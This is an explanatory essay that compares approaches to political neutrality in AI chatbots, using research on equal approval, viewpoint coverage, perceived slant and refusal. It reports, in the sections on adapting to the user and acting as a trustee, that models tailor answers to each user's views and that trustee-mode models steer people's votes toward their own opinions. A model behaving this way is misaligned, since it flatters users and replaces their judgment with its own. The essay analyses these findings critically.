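Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is impossible whether or not a median exists, because every response takes some position. Neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Neutrality is technically difficult too, because people with political views produce the training data and rate the answers, and because a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a biased answer.

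These arguments rule out perfect neutrality between all values, but most companies promise less than that. They leave open whether a model can give both sides of the death penalty debate an equal hearing. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies each to the question of whether the United States should abolish the death penalty.

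| Level | Technique | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model lists the states that have the death penalty | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Somebody must decide what is reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model argues for abolition and labels its answer as left-leaning | A labelled answer can still sway people |
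| One system | Uniform neutrality | Users in Texas and Massachusetts get the same answer | That answer can be one-sided |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model takes the user's side | It may entrench the user's biases |
| One system | System transparency | The company publishes the model's leanings | Informed users can still be swayed |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different models take different sides | Most models lean the same way |

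The eight can't all be applied together, because uniform neutrality requires a model to ignore what it knows about the user, while reflective neutrality requires it to use that knowledge.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models used for single answers. They decided in advance that questions about voting procedures or human rights should get a direct answer, questions of political opinion should get several views, and harmful requests should be refused. On 3,000 prompts built from 150 political questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of cases, and Llama 3.3 in about 8%. On statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time.

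GPT-4o also classified all the answers, including its own, and human checks of 15 answers per dataset found only 75% agreement. All these models are now several generations old, but it remains relevant that Claude's answers on human rights counted as mistakes only because the researchers regarded those rights as settled. The Declaration protects the right to change one's religion, for example, but some governments punish people for doing so.

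### Equal approval from opposing camps

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval, under which an answer should get high and equal approval from opposing sides. This standard depends on which answer people accept rather than which position they support.

Stray and colleagues turn this into a calculation with two steps. They first discard every answer that is Pareto dominated, treating each side as one person. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the sides. Here is the calculation for six of the eight kinds of answer in their study, using average approval across all 20 issues:

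| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Pareto dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | No |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | No |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | No |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | Yes, by the balanced answer |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | No |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | No |

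Grok's default appeals to the two sides as evenly as the balanced answer does, but both sides like it less, so the balanced answer wins. On the death penalty, the balanced answer has a paragraph on justice for victims and deterrence, a paragraph on wrongful convictions and the value of life, and a sentence on the trade-offs. When Stray and colleagues repeated the calculation issue by issue, the balanced answer won on 60% of issues, and no other kind of answer won on more than 15%.

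A majority may not prefer a balanced answer. Each side gave its highest average approval to an answer that argued its own case, so if one side had 51% of the population, its one-sided answer might win a vote. But the difference at stake would probably be small. When participants rated fairness instead of approval, they scored balanced answers at most 2% lower than answers from their own side. This is the best evidence that people disagree less about how to answer than about positions, though it comes only from Americans and issues with two sides.

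Three camps make the calculation harder. With two, a continuous range of undominated answers that runs from one camp's favourites to the other's must include one with equal approval. With three, it can miss that point, and different measures of balance can then select different answers. Suppose camps A, B and C rate two drafts:

| | A | B | C | Largest gap | Lowest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
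| Draft one | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Draft two | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Minimising the gap selects draft one, while maximising the lowest approval selects draft two, which A and C both prefer. Stray and colleagues found that the two measures gave similar results in their data, but they tested only two sides.

When one camp is much larger than the other, equal approval can select an answer that most people like less. Suppose 95% of people are in one camp and 5% in the other. One answer gets 0.80 approval from the large camp and 0.55 from the small one, and another gets 0.62 from both. Equal approval selects the second answer, although average approval across the population falls from 0.79 to 0.62. Stray and colleagues defend this by arguing that smaller groups often have less power and that the aim is to keep everyone using the same source of information. They also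 allow for other versions, such as approval in proportion to a camp's size.

Equal approval can also give a camp more influence if it is harder to please. If conservatives gave low ratings to every answer that mentioned the case for legal abortion, the method would favour answers that said less about it. Someone also has to decide which camps count. Stray and colleagues suggest a clustering method that picks k views and guarantees representation to any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population. A group with 5% of the population is therefore guaranteed representation only if the answer includes at least 20 views.

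### Presenting the range of reasonable views

A model can also try to cover the range of views without checking whether people approve of the answer. On the death penalty, it might include keeping the penalty only for terrorism and halting executions until courts make fewer mistakes, as well as abolition and retention. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules for contested questions.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how much of the range a model covers:

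1. About 1,200 Americans each answered three of 60 questions in their own words.
2. They rated how well the answers of eight models represented their view, from 1 to 5.
3. They voted on one another's statements, and software grouped people who voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint.
4. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4.

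A question on gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covers only two of them, stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), scores 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, which gives the same answer 0.66.

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score. Even when Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was only 0.69. These figures could easily shift, because only about 60 people answered each question. About three of them held the mixed position on guns, and a lower rating from one of the three could cut the example answer's score from 0.33 to 0.17.

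Automated scoring could use larger samples, but it has its own problems. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training models to cover more views, and acknowledges that the scores can depend on the checking software and the pass mark. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) finds that language models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains.

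Deciding which views are reasonable is harder than counting them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a definition under which an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Under that definition, a conspiracy theory is reasonable if it is popular enough, even when the evidence doesn't support it. Their own method relies on popularity among American participants, so a view that is common in Nigeria may not count.

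The choice can greatly change a model's results. The Decoder reports that in the Washington Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer territory, and this counted towards its score for balance. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on other models and treated that question as fringe. It kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

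| Conditions for GPT-5.5 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| The Post's instructions, including a 30-word limit | 80% |
| Word limit removed | 62% |
| All the Post's instructions removed | 34% |
| Fringe questions removed as well | 16% |

Removing the fringe questions cut the remaining one-sided answers by about half, though the model had not changed. The 30% threshold has no special justification, and 10% or 40% would have produced a different figure.

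### Asking for neutrality

A company could instruct its model to be neutral and let readers judge the result. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested this in the United States. They asked 24 models 30 political questions and had people compare the anonymous answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations.

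*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. On the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition because executions can't be undone, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged that answer left-leaning. When the researchers asked for neutrality, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states disagree.

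Asking for neutrality reduced perceived slant, especially among Republicans. People also thought the neutral answers were better and trusted them more. Hall's newsletter Free Systems reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when readers scored them as unslanted.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Stray and colleagues that people most approve of answers from their own side. The ratings of unslanted answers are weaker evidence about preferences, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying answers by how they had instructed the model to write them. In both studies, though, people rated neutral or balanced answers well.

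An answer can seem neutral and still omit views. Harrison notes that the neutral answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex", so readers may have responded partly to tone. Comparing their results with the slant ratings, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation (−0.41) between neutrality and coverage. OpenAI's o4-mini had the second-highest slant rating but the best coverage on the political questions. Hall acknowledges that a neutral manner can reinforce the status quo.

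### Declining to answer

A model could respond to the death penalty question by saying it doesn't discuss the subject. Users can't easily misread this response, and it treats the two sides alike if the model declines questions from both.

The main objection to refusal is that it withholds information people may need. Fisher and colleagues give the example of members of a minority who want to know their rights. How much refusal helps the stronger side depends on what else people can read. One chatbot's refusals probably change little in a country with many newspapers, but the objection becomes stronger as more people rely on chatbots for political information.

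A company might instead let its model discuss politics but train it never to change anyone's mind. Developers could measure people's voting intentions before and after a conversation and penalise any shift, but Stray explains that this would also penalise shifts caused by good arguments. If new evidence showed that a state had executed innocent people, the model would have to hide or dispute that evidence when talking to supporters of the death penalty, to keep their opinions from changing.

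### Adapting to the user or the place

A model that adapts to its users would support abolishing the death penalty when talking to an opponent of it and keeping it when talking to a supporter. Models can already do this. Timoneda gave six assistants information about users' tastes and asked them about pineapple on pizza. Every assistant moved towards the user's preference, by between 1.72 points (Mistral) and 4.34 points (Grok) for each step towards liking pineapple, on a scale with its neutral point at 5. Timoneda concludes that the assistants' restraint on political topics is a choice, not an inability to adapt.

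A model that adapts to each user doesn't need a common position, but users may hear only what they already believe. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model can represent every view across its users while agreeing with each of them. An audit of its combined answers would find excellent coverage, but no user would see that coverage. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once they had information about the user's beliefs.

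A model that adapted its default to the user's country would avoid imposing one country's majority view on another, but it would often have no obvious answer to choose. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined survey questions asked in many countries and found that in 56.8% of question-and-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. In those cases, any default for the country would leave out at least two in five people.

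A model could also go beyond a user's opinions and work out what would be good for them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared two ways for a model to vote on a person's behalf. A delegate predicts how the person would vote. A trustee estimates how much the person would benefit from each outcome, and votes for the larger benefit. In one version, the model scores the short-term and long-term benefits from 0 to 100 and combines them as

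α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score,

where α is the weight on the short term. Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote scores 60 and 50. If α is 0.8, no wins by 58 to 46. If α is 0.2, yes wins by 64 to 52. The person's vote depends on a number that somebody else chose.

The researchers used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters, then had four models vote on policies on their behalf. They also recorded each model's own default vote. Some policies were contested, such as raising immigration, and others had broad expert support, such as requiring vaccinations for school. The table shows how often a model's votes on contested policies matched its default when, as trustee, it gave most weight to the long term.

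| | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |

On immigration, average support for an increase rose from 59% under delegates to 92% under trustees. Trustees, which supposedly voted in each person's interests, gave Republicans and Democrats much more similar votes and moved Republicans' votes most of the way towards the model's own opinions.

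Trustees also agreed with experts more often, with support for limiting carbon emissions rising from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a potential benefit to weigh against the bias on contested policies. But the models' own defaults matched the experts on every policy where experts had a consensus, so a general drift towards those defaults would produce both the agreement and the bias. The experiment therefore can't show that the trustees reasoned better about people's interests. Since the voters were invented, it also can't show whether real people would have accepted the trustees' judgment.

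### Offering several models

Companies could offer models with different leanings instead of building one to suit everybody. A user who asked about the death penalty would choose between, say, a progressive model that favoured abolishing it and a conservative one that favoured keeping it. Hall tells Harrison that this would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone, but worries that people would hear only what they already believe.

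Newspapers offer a precedent for disclosing a political leaning. Free Systems cites research finding that almost 90% of American urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised their connection to a party, so readers knew each paper's leaning. Chatbots haven't reached that point. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots, two of them openly political, and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the political shift in Washington. A label may also mislead, as with Gab's supposedly conservative Arya.

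A market in models would still leave some people out. Two models, one for each party, would suit neither Gail nor Hugo, whose strong opinions cross party lines. They would need a model that adapted to them individually, or a market that offered a model for each common combination of views.

### What somebody still has to decide

Most of these alternatives don't eliminate the problem of combining people's opinions. They move it to another decision:

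| Alternative | Decision that remains |
|---|---|
| Approximate centre | Which issues and which population to measure |
| Equal approval | Which camps count, and how to measure balance between them |
| Range of views | Which views to include, and how much space each gets |
| Asking for neutrality | Whose perception of slant to trust |
| Declining | Which topics to decline |
| Adapting to the place | Each country's own default |
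| Adapting to the user | What to tell a user whose views are unknown |
| Acting as a trustee | What is good for the user, and how much the future counts |
| Several models | Which model people get if they don't choose |

Adapting to each user and letting people choose a model come closest to avoiding aggregation, since one person's opinions don't affect another's answer. But neither supplies a default stance for someone who hasn't described their views or chosen a model, such as a person who asks a new phone's assistant about the death penalty. Declining to answer every contested question would avoid aggregation even for that person, but deciding which questions are contested would still require it.

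Presenting several views can recreate the majority cycle. Suppose an answer has 300 words to divide among three equally large camps, and each camp only wants as many words as possible for its own view.

| Division | Words for A | Words for B | Words for C | Majority for the next division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 | A and B |
| Second | 150 | 150 | 0 | B and C |
| Third | 0 | 210 | 90 | A and C, who return to the first |

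No division of words among three camps is stable, because two camps can always gain by taking words from the third. But the fairness ratings in the study by Stray and colleagues, along with Sauermann's committee experiment, suggest that people may not be this selfish. An equal division might therefore last because people accept it as fair, even though a majority could gain by changing it.

The losing camps also lose less than they would if the model stated a position. Camp C's argument might shrink from 100 words to 60, but users could still read it. But equal division depends on how the company counts camps. If camp A persuaded the company that it was two camps with slightly different reasons, each of the four camps would get 75 words, and A's side would have 150.
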